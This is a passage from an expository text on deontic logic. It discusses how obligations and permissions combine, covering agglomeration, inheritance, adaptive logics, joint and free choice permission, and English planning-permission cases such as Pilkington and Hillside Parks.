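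This answer stops the formal derivation but leaves a similar problem. Let A be Agamemnon's furthering the expedition, B his sparing Iphigenia, and C his burning his tent. From O(A), inheritance gives O(A ∨ C). He can spare Iphigenia and burn his tent, so he can do (A ∨ C) ∧ B, and Beirlaen's rule makes that a duty. This duty does not logically imply C, since A ∧ B would also satisfy it. But he can't do both A and B, so he can fulfil the duty only by burning his tent. C could be anything else that he can combine with sparing Iphigenia. It seems that no restriction on agglomeration will be enough by itself while inheritance applies freely to duties that are already in conflict.

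### Joining the norms themselves

Van Fraassen, and Horty after him, took account of where obligations come from. Their method starts with a code of norms that someone has laid down, groups the norms into maximal consistent subsets, and works out what follows from each subset. A subset is maximal consistent if its members are jointly consistent and adding any other norm from the code would make them inconsistent.

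The norms {A, ¬A, L}, where L now means "the warning lamp is lit", have two maximal consistent subsets, {A, L} and {¬A, L}. In the credulous version of the method, something is obligatory if it follows from at least one of these subsets. In the sceptical version, it must follow from both.

| Is it obligatory? | Credulous | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no |
| ¬A | yes | no |
| L | yes | yes |
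| A ∧ L | yes | no |
| ¬A ∧ L | yes | no |
| A ∧ ¬A | no | no |

Neither version explodes, since B, "the outer door is open", follows from neither subset. In the credulous version, A ∨ B is obligatory because {A, L} implies it and ¬A because {¬A, L} does, but no single subset implies both. Smith's norms, F ∨ S and ¬F, are consistent and so form a single subset. That subset implies S, so in both versions he ought to do the service.

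The sceptical version restores full agglomeration, since if every subset implies X and every subset implies Y, then every subset implies X ∧ Y. It also rules out conflicts of obligation, even when the norms themselves conflict, so the crew have no duty about the inner door until somebody settles the matter. If the norms require a rescuer to save each of two people and she can save only one, the sceptical version gives her the disjunctive duty that Zimmerman defended, to save one or the other. Those who believe in dilemmas will prefer the credulous version, in which both duties remain.

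Horty also allows some norms to take priority over others, so that only the subsets containing the strongest norms count. If the fire rules outrank the medical rules, only {¬A, L} remains. The crew then ought to shut the inner door and light the lamp in either version.

As Boylan observes, the credulous version does not validate Consistent Agglomeration, and by the derivation above it can't, since it allows conflicts and validates inheritance. It also fails to join duties that look harmless. Suppose that the medical code consists of the single norm "inner door open and lamp lit", and the fire code of the single norm "inner door shut and radio on". Each norm then forms a maximal consistent subset by itself. The crew ought to have the lamp lit, and they ought to have the radio on, but it doesn't follow that they ought to have the lamp lit and the radio on. It would follow if the codes had contained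 four short norms instead of two long ones.

This sensitivity is sometimes right. If the only reason to light the lamp is that the inner door is open, a crew that shuts the door has no need of the lamp, so the requirements about the lamp and the door belong together. But where the drafters put two requirements into one sentence to save space, the difference is an accident of drafting. The method therefore depends on a decision about what counts as one norm, which logic alone does not settle.

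### Goble's restriction of inheritance

Goble also developed a family of logics, called DPM, that work on the obligations directly and allow inheritance only where there is no conflict. Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012), in *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance*, give his rule as follows:

If ⊢ A → B, then ⊢ P(A) → (O(A) → O(B)).

P(A) still abbreviates ¬O(¬A), so applying the rule to a duty requires the premise that there is no contrary duty. One can infer O(B) from O(A ∧ B) together with P(A ∧ B), but not from O(A ∧ B) alone.

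The simplest system, DPM.1, combines this rule with full agglomeration, replacement of equivalents and the axiom that logical truths are obligatory. In the airlock conflict, agglomeration still produces O(A ∧ ¬A), but the crew can't derive O(B) from it. That would require P(A ∧ ¬A), which means that the logical truth ¬(A ∧ ¬A) is not obligatory and so contradicts the axiom. The roundabout derivation through A ∨ B fails at line 3 because it requires P(A), which the fire rules make false.

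DPM.1 leaves the crew with a duty to do something contradictory. Goble therefore proposed a second system, DPM.2, which also restricts agglomeration, so that O(A) and O(B) combine only given P(A ∧ B). Strasser and colleagues prefer a variant, DPM.2′, that instead requires P(A) and P(B). Suppose that the crew ought to have the inner door open, ought to have it shut, and ought to have the lamp lit, and that no duty forbids having the door open with the lamp lit. In DPM.2, it follows that they ought to have the door open and the lamp lit. In DPM.2′ this does not follow, because a duty already in conflict can't combine with any other. Goble also held that adding the no-conflicts axiom to such a logic should turn it back into SDL, a test that DPM.2′ meets and DPM.2 fails.

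Even if a logic avoids full explosion, where one conflict makes every B obligatory, it might still imply from one conflict that O(B) or O(¬B) holds for every B, so that nothing is optional. Strasser and colleagues report that DPM.1 and DPM.2′, like DPM.2, avoid this result, even when there are further duties that do not conflict.

The main drawback is that the reasoner has to supply the permissions. Smith's premises don't state that he may serve without fighting, so in DPM.1 he can't conclude that he ought to serve until someone adds P(S ∧ ¬F). The reasoner has to decide, outside the logic, which permissions are safe to add. In a long list of interlocking rules, O(¬A) may follow from the premises without anyone noticing. Adding P(A), which is equivalent to the negation of O(¬A), then produces a contradiction, from which everything follows by ordinary logic.

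### Adaptive logics

Adaptive logics automate the search for safe permissions by, in effect, treating every duty as free of conflict until the premises imply otherwise. Each has a "lower limit logic" of inferences that always stand, a set of "abnormalities", which are formulas assumed false as far as possible, and a "strategy" for cases where the premises imply that some abnormality is true without implying which. In the systems that Strasser and colleagues propose, the lower limit is DPM.1 or DPM.2′, and the abnormalities are conflicts of the form O(A) ∧ O(¬A).

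A fact about the DPM logics links these parts. If A logically implies B, then O(A) implies that either O(B) holds or there is a conflict about A. From O(A), one may therefore derive O(B) on the condition that there is no conflict about A. If a conflict turns up later in the proof, one marks the line, and it no longer counts. Smith can conclude O(S) on the condition that there is no duty against serving without fighting, and since his premises contain no conflict, the conclusion stands. Whenever the premises are consistent in SDL, these adaptive logics give exactly the conclusions that SDL gives.

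Straßer's (2010) *An Adaptive Logic Framework for Conditional Obligations and Deontic Dilemmas* applies the method to a real conflict. Anne and Bob are drowning, and a rescuer can reach only one of them. Let A now be saving Anne and B saving Bob.

1. O(A), a premise.
2. O(B), a premise.
3. O(¬(A ∧ B)), a premise standing for the fact that she can't save both.
4. O(A ∨ B), from line 1, on condition that there is no conflict about A.
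5. O(A ∨ B), from line 2, on condition that there is no conflict about B.
6. Either there is a conflict about A or there is a conflict about B, from lines 1 to 3.

Line 6 takes several steps to derive. Lines 2 and 3 agglomerate to O(B ∧ ¬A). If there is no duty contrary to this one, inheritance gives O(¬A), which conflicts with line 1. If there is a contrary duty, it is O(¬(B ∧ ¬A)), which agglomerates with line 3 to a duty equivalent to O(¬B), and this conflicts with line 2.

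So at least one of the conditions on lines 4 and 5 fails, but the premises don't determine which. Under the cautious reliability strategy, both conditions are suspect, so both lines are withdrawn. Under minimal abnormality, the strategy Straßer prefers, one assumes no more conflicts than necessary. One conflict is enough to make line 6 true, and whichever conflict that is, the other line still gives O(A ∨ B), so the rescuer ought to save Anne or Bob. Conee and Zimmerman reach the same disjunctive duty by denying that she has a duty to save either in particular, whereas here lines 1 and 2 still hold.

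The adaptive logic built on DPM.2′ also preserves the conclusion that the man ought to hand over Jane's letter. The only conflict that follows from the premises is the one about Jones, so the duties about Tom can combine as usual.

In the adaptive approach, however, new information can undo old conclusions. If Smith learns that he also has a duty not to do alternative service, he can no longer conclude that he ought to do it. In SDL, adding premises never removes a conclusion, but people do seem to revise their conclusions when they find another rule. The preferred strategy is also computationally harder than the cautious one. Unlike van Fraassen's method, the adaptive approach treats all premises about obligation alike and gives no special standing to norms that someone has laid down.

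### Duties and expectations

All these repairs assume that joining duties is normally right and goes wrong only when there is a conflict. Boylan supports this assumption with evidence from ordinary English, comparing two uses of "ought" and "should". In "John should be here by ten, because he promised", "should" is deontic, meaning that it concerns what is required or advisable. In "John should be here by ten, because the bus takes half an hour", it is epistemic and expresses an expectation. Boylan argues that deontic "ought" obeys Consistent Agglomeration and epistemic "ought" does not.

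His main epistemic example is an office building with 26 workers, each of whom takes a sick day about once a month. Alice should be in today, Bob should be in today, and so on down to Zadie. But it is false that everyone should be in today, because on most days somebody is ill. Agglomeration fails here only when there are many conjuncts. If we count a month as thirty days and treat the absences as independent, the chance that Alice and Bob are both in is about 93%. The chance that everyone in a group is in falls below one half when the group reaches 21 workers, and for all 26 it is about 41%.

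Duties do not weaken in this way. If you ought to help each of Alice, Billy, Carol and Daniel, then you ought to help all four, and the same holds for longer lists. Boylan also points out that it sounds contradictory to tell someone that she should go to the cinema and should go to Johnny's house, but may not do both.

In another of his examples, Alice has a headache and asks whether she should take both Advil and Aleve. Billy says it isn't safe to take both. If he then tells her she should take the Advil, he is committed to her not taking the Aleve. Agglomeration explains this, since if she ought to take each, she ought to take both, which Billy has denied. The inference is also an instance of Smith's argument, because a duty to take the Advil and a duty not to take both imply a duty not to take the Aleve.

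The cinema example is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone who believes in dilemmas will say that "you should do each and may not do both" describes a dilemma, and that it sounds wrong only because no one has given a story that makes sense of it. The advice about the tablets and the help for four friends are better evidence, since speakers join duties without hesitation in these ordinary cases.

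Boylan considers apparent deontic counterexamples to agglomeration. A traveller has a twelve-hour layover in Paris, and a friend tells him that he should see the Centre Pompidou, that he should see the Eiffel Tower, and that he should see the Louvre, but that he really shouldn't do all three. Boylan replies that the separate recommendations are prima facie and the last remark is advice all things considered. His evidence is that the traveller can answer, "So there must be at least one that I should not try to see", which would not follow if all-things-considered duties did not agglomerate. The corresponding remark about the office, "so it's not true that Alice should be in today", is false. This contrast is good evidence that the office case doesn't rest on a similar shift of meaning.

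Jackson's chariots, Boylan argues, involve a different shift, from what Attila ought to do to what Genghis ought to do.

To explain why the two uses of "ought" differ, Boylan proposes that "it ought to be that A" is true when some best proposition implies A, and that any two best propositions must be compatible with each other. The two uses differ in how a general proposition can rank against the specific ways for it to be true. When a fair coin is tossed, "heads or tails" is more likely than "heads" and more likely than "tails", so a general proposition can be a better expectation than any of its specific versions. It can't be a better choice than all of them, because nobody sensibly prefers pie to ice cream while preferring ice cream to every particular kind of pie. Hence among options for action there is always a best specific one, and everything that ought to be done follows from it,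 just as in the acceptable-worlds reading. If two desserts are equally good and having both would make you ill, the best option is "one or the other", and only the disjunction is a duty. In the office there is no best specific option. The best propositions include "Alice is in", the corresponding proposition for each of the other workers, and "not everyone is in". Any two of these are compatible, but all 27 together are not.

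Boylan uses the office example to argue against the method of maximal consistent subsets, at least in its credulous version. One maximal consistent subset contains all 26 propositions of the form "so-and-so is in", and it implies that everyone should be in, which is false. Another contains "not everyone is in" and everyone's presence except Alice's, and it implies that Alice should not be in. Horty might rank "not everyone is in" above the others, which would remove the first result but not the second. The sceptical version does no better, since no worker is present according to every subset, and so it is no longer true that Alice should be in. These objections count against using one semantics for both kinds of "ought", but not against using the method only for norms.

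Because Boylan's theory keeps inheritance, the derivation from O(A) and O(¬A) applies to it, and it cannot allow conflicts unless he adjusts it. If Sophie's options are incomparable, so that slightly improving one child's prospects would not settle her choice, he can require only comparable best options to be compatible, and join duties only in those cases. Alternatively, he can deny that Sophie's duties hold by the same standard. "You must clean your room, even though you aren't going to" sounds incoherent. But if a child must be home by nine according to her father and in bed by ten according to her mother, we can add that she may well do neither, because we have not adopted either parent's standard. People who say that Sophie must save her daughter and must save her son are likewise not committed to expecting both, which suggests to Boylan that they too are switching between standards.

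## Why separate permissions do not add up to a joint permission

Whether duties combine is disputed, but even in SDL, separate weak permissions don't imply a joint permission. In the airlock example, let A mean that the inner door is open and B that the outer door is open. Suppose there are two acceptable worlds, one where only the inner door is open and one where only the outer door is open. P(A) and P(B) are true, but A ∧ B is true in neither world, so P(A ∧ B) is false. The separate permissions don't imply that the combination is forbidden either. If it were safe to have both doors open, we would add an acceptable world where they are, and P(A) and P(B) would still be true.

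Permission resembles possibility in that two acts can each be permitted without being permitted together, just as a tossed coin can land heads and can land tails but can't do both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Islamic thinkers drew analogies between deontic notions and notions such as necessity and possibility at least as early as the tenth century.

Someone might want to add agglomeration for P to SDL as an extra axiom. But suppose that an act A is optional:

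1. P(A), a premise.
2. P(¬A), a premise.
3. P(A ∧ ¬A), from lines 1 and 2 by agglomeration.
4. O(¬(A ∧ ¬A)), by necessitation.
5. ¬P(A ∧ ¬A), from line 4 by the definition of P.

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other, so no act could be optional. Even putting on your left shoe first would be either obligatory or forbidden.

Limiting the axiom to logically compatible acts doesn't help. P obeys inheritance in SDL, since an acceptable world that contains an act also contains whatever follows from it. If A is optional, P(A) and P(¬A) both hold, and inheritance takes P(A) to P(A ∨ B). When B is compatible with ¬A, so is A ∨ B, and the limited axiom gives P((A ∨ B) ∧ ¬A). Inheritance then gives P(B). A parallel derivation covers any B compatible with A, so if a single act is optional, every possible act is permitted. Goble's result for duties has the same form, but it requires two conflicting duties,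 whereas optional acts are common.

### Checking acts in pairs

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo are the whole crew of a spacecraft, and that the only rule about spacewalks is that somebody must stay in the cabin. Let A, B and C mean that Ana, Ben and Cleo respectively are outside. Three of the acceptable worlds are these:

| Acceptable world | Ana (A) | Ben (B) | Cleo (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | outside | outside | inside |
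| 2 | outside | inside | outside |
| 3 | inside | outside | outside |

Any two of the spacewalks A, B and C may be permitted together even though all three are not. In that case P(A ∧ B), P(A ∧ C) and P(B ∧ C) are true, but P(A ∧ B ∧ C) is false. A flight controller who approves each spacewalk separately and then checks every pair for conflicts will not find the problem with sending out all three.

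Checking every pair and triple of permitted acts can still miss a joint prohibition. If at least one member of a crew of ten must stay inside, any nine may be outside together, and the prohibition applies only to all ten together. Limits on total risk work in much the same way. Obligations in SDL, by contrast, require no checking of combinations, because both agglomeration and distribution hold for O.

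### Patterns of joint permission

A set of acts is jointly permitted when some acceptable world contains all of them. In SDL, every subset of a jointly permitted set is also jointly permitted, because a world that contains all the acts contains any selection of them. The empty set is jointly permitted because SDL requires at least one acceptable world.

SDL imposes no other restriction on which sets of acts are jointly permitted, as long as the acts are logically independent. To prove this, take any collection of sets of acts that includes the empty set and every subset of each of its members. For each set in the collection, make one acceptable world in which the agent does exactly the acts in that set. A set is then jointly permitted if and only if the agent does every act in it in one of these worlds, which means that it is a subset of some member of the collection. Since the collection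 includes all such subsets, the jointly permitted sets are exactly those in the collection.

Knowing that each act is permitted therefore tells us very little about which combinations are permitted. With two acts, the pair may or may not be permitted. With three acts, each of the three pairs may or may not be permitted, which gives eight patterns. If all three pairs are permitted, the triple may or may not be, which brings the total to nine. There are 114 patterns for four acts and 6,894 for five.

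A shorter way to describe a pattern is to list its minimal forbidden sets. A set is minimal forbidden when it is not jointly permitted but removing any one act leaves a set that is. Every forbidden set contains at least one, since we can keep removing acts until removing any other would leave a permitted set. So a set is jointly permitted exactly when it contains no minimal forbidden set. The list for the airlock has one entry, the pair of open doors, and the list for the three spacewalkers has one entry with three members. Each entry corresponds to a duty, such as O(¬(A ∧ B ∧ C)).

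But the list of minimal forbidden sets can be long. Suppose that someone may do any four of ten acts but no five of them. The minimal forbidden sets are then all 252 sets of five. No list for ten acts can be longer. The ten acts can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders. A given set of five acts fills the first five places in 5! × 5! = 14,400 of these orders. A set of any other size fills the opening places in more of them, for example 17,280 for a set of four or six. No order can begin with two different sets from the list, because one would then contain the other, and the larger would not be minimal. So the list has at most 3,628,800 ÷ 14,400 = 252 sets.

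The same argument works for any number of acts n. The maximum is the middle binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose half of the n acts (rounded down if n is odd), which is 184,756 for twenty acts. Emanuel Sperner proved this theorem in 1928. These numbers are the lengths of explicit lists, but a long list can sometimes be replaced by a short rule, such as "at most four of these ten". The length becomes a practical problem when the prohibitions follow no simple pattern.

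### The surgeon's permission

Distribution does hold for P. Let I mean that a surgeon incises a patient and N that she gives the patient an anaesthetic. She may do both, so P(I ∧ N) is true, and P(I) follows. But P(I) means only that there is some acceptable way to incise. If the acceptable worlds are one where she does both and one where she does neither, she may incise only if she gives the anaesthetic, so O(I → N) is true and P(I ∧ ¬N) is false, even though P(I) is true.

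A surgeon who infers from P(I), the permission to incise, that she may cut a conscious patient is agglomerating permissions. She combines P(I) with P(¬N), the permission not to anaesthetise, which holds because she gives no anaesthetic in the world where she doesn't operate. The mistake is harder to notice because one of the two "acts" is an omission.

For the same reason, the patterns of joint permission above do not show whether one act is permitted only together with another. The set {I} counts as jointly permitted even though no acceptable world contains the incision without the anaesthetic. If the anaesthetic were optional, the same sets would be jointly permitted, namely {I}, {N}, {I, N} and the empty set. To distinguish the two situations, we have to list the omissions ¬I and ¬N alongside the acts. Then {I, ¬N} is a minimal forbidden set only if the incision requires the anaesthetic.

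Open permission to do two things together does not imply open permission to do each. If "she may incise" means that every way of incising is acceptable, it does not follow from her permission to incise and anaesthetise. Ordinary speakers often seem to have this stronger meaning in mind, as they do when they take "you may have tea or coffee" to offer a free choice. That would explain why P(I) sounds like permission to incise without anaesthetic, though in SDL it means only that some acceptable course of action includes incising.

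### One permission combined with many duties

SDL does allow us to join a permission with a duty: O(A) and P(B) imply P(A ∧ B). The proof assumes that the conclusion is false and derives a contradiction:

1. O(A), a premise.
2. P(B), a premise.
3. O(¬(A ∧ B)), the assumption that A ∧ B is not permitted.
4. O(A → ¬B), from line 3 by replacement of equivalents.
5. O(¬B), from lines 1 and 4 by K.
6. ¬O(¬B), from line 2 by the definition of P.

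In terms of worlds, some acceptable world contains B. Since every acceptable world contains A, that one contains both.

We can combine one permission with any number of duties in this way, but not with a second permission. The airlock crew may open the inner door, must keep the lamp lit, and must keep at least one door shut. So they may have the inner door open, the outer door shut and the lamp lit. Similarly, P(I) and O(I → N) imply P(I ∧ N), so the surgeon's permission and duty together permit her to incise under anaesthetic. Reading a permission together with all the duties in force is therefore a good way to avoid the mistake described above.

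This mixed principle is the K axiom in another form. If we write ¬C for B and use replacement of equivalents, its contrapositive is that O(A) and O(A → C) imply O(C). Logics that give up agglomeration for duties but keep inheritance therefore lose the mixed principle too. Suppose that the medical rules require the inner door to be open, and the safety rules require at least one door to be shut. If "obligatory" means "required by at least one of the codes", the crew have no duty to shut the outer door, since neither code alone requires it. So they ought to open the inner door, they may open the outer door, and they may not have both open. No two of their duties conflict, yet a crew that used this permission would have to break one of the codes. This is a further drawback of rejecting agglomeration for duties, besides the loss of Smith's argument.

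### Explicit permissions, one at a time

In SDL, a permission is a fact about acceptable worlds. Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre developed, starts instead from a code of norms. Each norm is a pair (a, x), where a is a condition and x is what the norm requires or permits under that condition. If G is the set of obligating norms, out(G, a) is everything G requires in situation a, along with the logical consequences of those requirements. The condition of an unconditional norm is ⊤, which stands for any logical truth.

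Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, explain how such a code generates permissions. The simplest kind is negative permission, the counterpart of weak permission: x is permitted in situation a unless ¬x is in out(G, a). For explicit permissions there is a separate set of permissive norms, which we can call E. The resulting notion is static permission:

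x is statically permitted in situation a if and only if x is in out(G, a), or x is in out(G ∪ {(b, y)}, a) for some single norm (b, y) in E.

To derive a static permission, we may use all the obligations and at most one explicit permission. In their example, G requires people who work to pay taxes, and E allows adults to vote. Unemployed adults then have static permission to vote because they are adults.

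Suppose the airlock manual contains the permissions (⊤, A) for the inner door and (⊤, B) for the outer door, and G contains the duty (⊤, L) to keep the lamp lit. Then A ∧ L and B ∧ L are both statically permitted. A ∧ B is not, because it follows only if we add both permissions to G at once, and static permission lets us add only one at a time. The mixed principle holds automatically, because every duty that follows from G still follows after we add one permission, so we can join the permitted act to any of those duties.

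Von Wright adopted a similar rule in his later work, after he stopped defining permission and obligation in terms of each other. Under his rule, something is permitted only if it follows from the contents of some obligating norms and at most one permissive norm. It makes sense to combine obligations but not permissions, because the crew must comply with all their duties in the same world but need not use all their permissions in the same world. If we combined all the permissions, a manual that let the crew open the inner door and also let them leave it shut would yield a contradiction, from which permission to do anything would follow.

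Static permission also differs from weak permission when the code doesn't mention a combination. If there were no rule against having both doors open, the crew would have weak permission to do it but still no static permission. A drafter who wants to permit the combination explicitly must add a norm for it, (⊤, A ∧ B), which also gives static permission for each door. As with the maximal consistent subsets of obligations, the result depends on how the drafter divides the text into norms, but here the dependence seems harmless because granting one licence for two acts differs from granting two licences.

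Pigozzi and van der Torre also describe dynamic permission, which protects explicit permissions against new prohibitions. An act is dynamically permitted if forbidding it would prevent someone from using a static permission. For example, unemployed people are dynamically permitted to vote, because a ban would stop unemployed adults from using their right to vote. In the airlock case, a new rule against having both doors open would still let the crew use either permission, so A ∧ B is not dynamically permitted.

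Conditional duties can also make a check of combined acts give the wrong result. Suppose the only norm is that people who work must pay taxes, and someone without a job considers taking one and not paying. Pigozzi and van der Torre point out that, under the simplest ways of calculating output, "work and pay no taxes" counts as negatively permitted, because the duty to pay does not arise until he works. A sensible check would first assume that he has the job and then work out what he must do.

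The definition of static permission also does not handle conflicts between norms. If the manual permits opening the inner door while a fire rule forbids it, adding the permission to G gives A and ¬A, from which everything follows, so everything is statically permitted. Somebody has to decide which norm prevails before applying the definition. Pigozzi and van der Torre mention one principle for this, from Eugenio Bulygin, that if a higher authority has permitted an act, a lower authority can no longer prohibit it.

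### Planning permissions

Courts in England and Wales have had to decide when a landowner may combine explicit permissions. Anyone who wants to build normally needs planning permission from the local authority. An owner may collect several permissions for the same site, even inconsistent ones, for example to see which scheme will sell best. The legislation contains no rule for combining them, so judges had to develop one.

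The leading case is *Pilkington v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1973). An owner had permission to build a bungalow on his plot, and built it. He then discovered that a previous owner had obtained permission for a bungalow on a different part of the plot, with the rest of the land to be used as a smallholding. When he started on the second bungalow, the authorities served him with an enforcement notice. The court held that he could not rely on the earlier permission. There was still room for the second bungalow, but the first one had destroyed the smallholding, and nobody had approved two bungalows on the site.

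The owner had made the same mistake as the surgeon. His predecessor's permission was P(A ∧ S), where A stands for the bungalow and S for the smallholding. This implies P(A), but only in the sense that there was an acceptable way to build that bungalow. The owner had ruled out that way by building the other bungalow first.

The UK Supreme Court reconsidered the principle in a dispute over a housing estate near Aberdyfi in Wales. Sales and Leggatt (2022) gave the judgment in *Hillside Parks Ltd (Appellant) v Snowdonia National Park Authority (Respondent)*, and the other three judges agreed. In 1967, the planning authority had approved 401 houses on about 29 acres, with a Master Plan that fixed the position of each house and the roads. More than half a century later, only 41 houses stood there, none built in accordance with the plan. The developer had obtained further permissions for particular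 parts of the site. One pair of houses stood where the Master Plan showed a road giving access to the whole northern part of the estate. The developer wanted to build the Master Plan's houses on the remaining vacant land.

Its lawyers argued that a permission for many buildings is a collection of permissions, one for each building, which the owner may combine with other permissions. They relied on a 1964 case about a permission for 28 houses, 14 on each side of a cul-de-sac. The developer there had built two detached houses under a different permission, which left no room for one of the rows, and then decided to build the other row. The judge declared this lawful. Sales and Leggatt decided that he was wrong. When an authority approves an estate, it considers the number of houses, the layout, the roads and drains, and whether the benefits of the whole outweigh the objections. Unless the authority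 clearly indicates otherwise, it can't be taken to have approved half of that scheme combined with something inconsistent on the other half.

The reasoning in the 1964 case has the same form as the argument that led to every possible act being permitted. The judge first weakened the permission for two rows to a permission for one row. He then combined this with a different permission, which was compatible with the single row but not with the whole scheme. Each step looks harmless, but together they permit a development that no authority has assessed. The Supreme Court avoids this by comparing whole permissions, as they were granted, before drawing consequences from them. Van Fraassen's method for duties likewise works on the norms themselves.

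Sales and Leggatt accept that a permission can't be split between parts of a site, but they reject the claim that it authorises building only if the owner finishes the whole scheme. Otherwise, people who had bought houses on an unfinished estate might find that their homes were unlawful. A developer who builds one row and stops has broken no rule, and what he has built remains lawful even if the rest later becomes impossible. This pattern of joint permission is roughly what SDL would lead us to expect. Any part of an approved scheme may be built, but a mixture of parts from inconsistent schemes may not. Departures from the plan matter only if they are material in the context of the scheme as a whole.

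Planning law allows more than static permission does in one respect. An owner may use two permissions on one site, even if their terms are inconsistent, as long as it is physically possible to carry out the second after the first. In a case from 1992, an owner had built a house under a permission that required him to keep the trees on the site. He also had permission for another house, which he couldn't build without felling some of them. The court held that the condition in the first permission did not invalidate the second. Static permission combines each permission with every obligation in the code, but here a duty attached to one permission did not restrict another.

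A developer who wants to combine parts of two schemes can apply for a new permission that covers the whole site and includes the changes. Calling a permission for a few houses a "variation" of the original is not enough without a plan that fits the changes into a coherent design. Three of the later permissions at Aberdyfi were called variations, but the developer produced no such plan.

In *Overlapping planning permissions after Hillside*, Ground describes a later appeal over two permissions to extend the same house, in which Ground's law firm represented an objector. Both permissions allowed the same ground-floor extension, but each allowed a different one on the first floor. The developer wanted an official certificate that he could build both, which would give him a larger extension than either permission showed. He relied on the rule that an owner can hold several permissions for one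 site and can sometimes carry out more than one of them. The planning inspector refused the certificate. Neither permission had a condition against building both, but that did not amount to a joint permission, because an authority considers each application on its own merits and has no duty to rule out combinations in advance.

In symbols, P(G ∧ F) and P(G ∧ H) do not imply P(G ∧ F ∧ H), where G is the shared ground floor and F and H are the two upper extensions. According to Ground, the inspector found that the proposals overlapped and excluded each other, and that the combined building would differ materially from both approved schemes. The overlap fits the Supreme Court's test of physical impossibility. The difference fits it less easily, since a building with both extensions always differs from a building with only one. But the difference becomes relevant if the drawings for F are read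 as approving a house with F and without H, because a builder then can't follow both sets of drawings, even if there is room for both extensions. Much therefore depends on whether a blank space on a drawing means that nothing is to be built there or merely leaves that part of the site open to another application.

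## Free choice permission

People who hear "you may work or relax" normally take it that they may work and that they may relax, and that the choice is up to them. Von Wright remarked on this in 1968, and logicians now call the inference from a permitted choice to each of its options free choice permission. Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, write the free choice principle as follows:

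P(A ∨ B) → (P(A) ∧ P(B))

The philosopher Hans Kamp treated free choice permission in the 1970s as a puzzle about ordinary language. "You may eat an apple or a pear" seems to imply that you may eat an apple and that you may eat a pear, whereas "you ate an apple or a pear" does not imply that you ate an apple. Barker (2010), in *Free choice permission as resource-sensitive reasoning*, stresses that the first sentence does not give permission to eat both, though it does not forbid it either. A logic of free choice therefore has to derive a separate permission for each option without also deriving permission to do both.

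SDL does not validate the principle, because P(A ∨ B) is true whenever A or B holds in some acceptable world. If the crew may open the airlock's inner door but never the outer one, it is still true in SDL that they may open the inner door or the outer door. Ross's letter raises a parallel problem for obligation, since a duty to mail the letter or burn it sounds like an offer of a choice.

### Two collapses

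Suppose we add the free choice principle to SDL as an axiom. Let A be any permitted act and B any act at all.

1. P(A), a premise.
2. P(A ∨ B), from line 1 by inheritance.
3. P(A) ∧ P(B), from line 2 by the free choice principle.
4. P(B), from line 3.

Under free choice permission, if anything is permitted, everything is. Governatori and Rotolo repeat an example from the literature, in which a diner who has permission to order soup no longer has any duty to pay. They point out that the derivation does not depend on defining P(A) as ¬O(¬A), since it uses only inheritance for P. In SDL the result is a contradiction. Logical truths are obligatory, and hence permitted, so something is always permitted. Everything is then permitted, including the impossible, which SDL rules out.

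Giving up inheritance blocks line 2, but a different derivation needs only replacement of equivalents:

1. P(A), a premise.
2. P((A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ ¬B)), from line 1 by replacement, because A holds exactly when it holds with B or holds without B.
3. P(A ∧ B) ∧ P(A ∧ ¬B), from line 2 by the free choice principle.

A permission for one act now extends to every combination that includes it. A diner who may order lunch may order lunch and leave without paying. Sven Ove Hansson calls one version of this example the vegetarian's free lunch. A surgeon who may incise may incise without an anaesthetic, and a crew who may open the inner door may have both doors open. Agglomeration would also require a permission to open the outer door. The consequences are still less severe than in the derivation by inheritance, because P(B) does not follow from P(A ∧ B) without inheritance.

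### Every way of doing it

Open permission validates free choice without any special axiom. An act has open permission when every way of performing it is acceptable, meaning that every world where it is done is acceptable. A ∨ B holds in every world where A holds and in every world where B holds. So if A ∨ B has open permission, all of those worlds are acceptable, and A and B each have open permission too.

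Open permission does not obey inheritance, since all the A-worlds may be acceptable when some of the B-worlds are not, so the derivation of P(B) from P(A) fails. The derivation by replacement is valid, but its conclusion is now correct. The worlds where A and B both hold are among the worlds where A holds, so if every way of doing A is acceptable, so is every way of doing A together with B. Open permissions therefore agglomerate, but only because either permission alone implies permission to do both.

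The difficulty is that hardly any act has open permission. The two doors and the warning lamp give eight worlds, of which three are acceptable. There are 2⁸ = 256 sets of worlds, each a proposition that a permission could be about. Open permission holds for the 2³ = 8 sets that contain only acceptable worlds, including the contradiction, which contains no worlds. Weak permission holds for the 256 − 2⁵ = 224 sets that contain at least one acceptable world. "The inner door is open" has only weak permission. A crew that needed open permission for everything could not open the inner door until somebody gave them a permission that also specified the state of the outer door, the lamp and everything else governed by a norm.

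Weak permission is too lax because it extends from an act to any vaguer description of it, which may leave out the conditions that make the act acceptable. Open permission, which extends to any more detailed description, is too strict because it holds only when no further detail could make the act unacceptable.

In a logic that Albert Anglberger, Norbert Gratzl and Olivier Roy published in 2015, the obligatory act is the least specific one that has this kind of permission. For the airlock, that is "at least one door is shut and the lamp is lit". This is the crew's only obligation, so they have no separate duty to keep the lamp lit. Governatori and Rotolo accept that this is harmless for checking whether someone complies with all the norms, but they object that some legal rules depend on separate duties. For example, it might be that only corporations have the full set of duties, while having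 two of them is enough to make a company a partnership.

In 2005, Nicholas Asher and Daniel Bonevac replaced "every way" with "normally". On their account, an act is permitted if performing it would normally bring no sanction, and obligatory if omitting it would normally bring one. A diner who may have soup or an eggroll, but not both, can conclude by default that she may have the eggroll. Their logic does not always allow equivalent conditions to be substituted for each other in "normally, if" statements. Governatori and Rotolo reply with the card-game rule that the player who leads must not play a trump. "It is obligatory not to play a trump" and "it is forbidden to play a trump" seem to state the same rule, but their translations into Asher and Bonevac's logic are not equivalent.

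### What the speaker implies

Perhaps "you may eat an apple or a pear" means only what SDL takes it to mean, and hearers infer the rest from the speaker's choice of words. Linguists call such an inference an implicature. For example, someone who says "some of the guests have left" usually conveys that not all have, but can add "in fact, all of them have" without contradiction.

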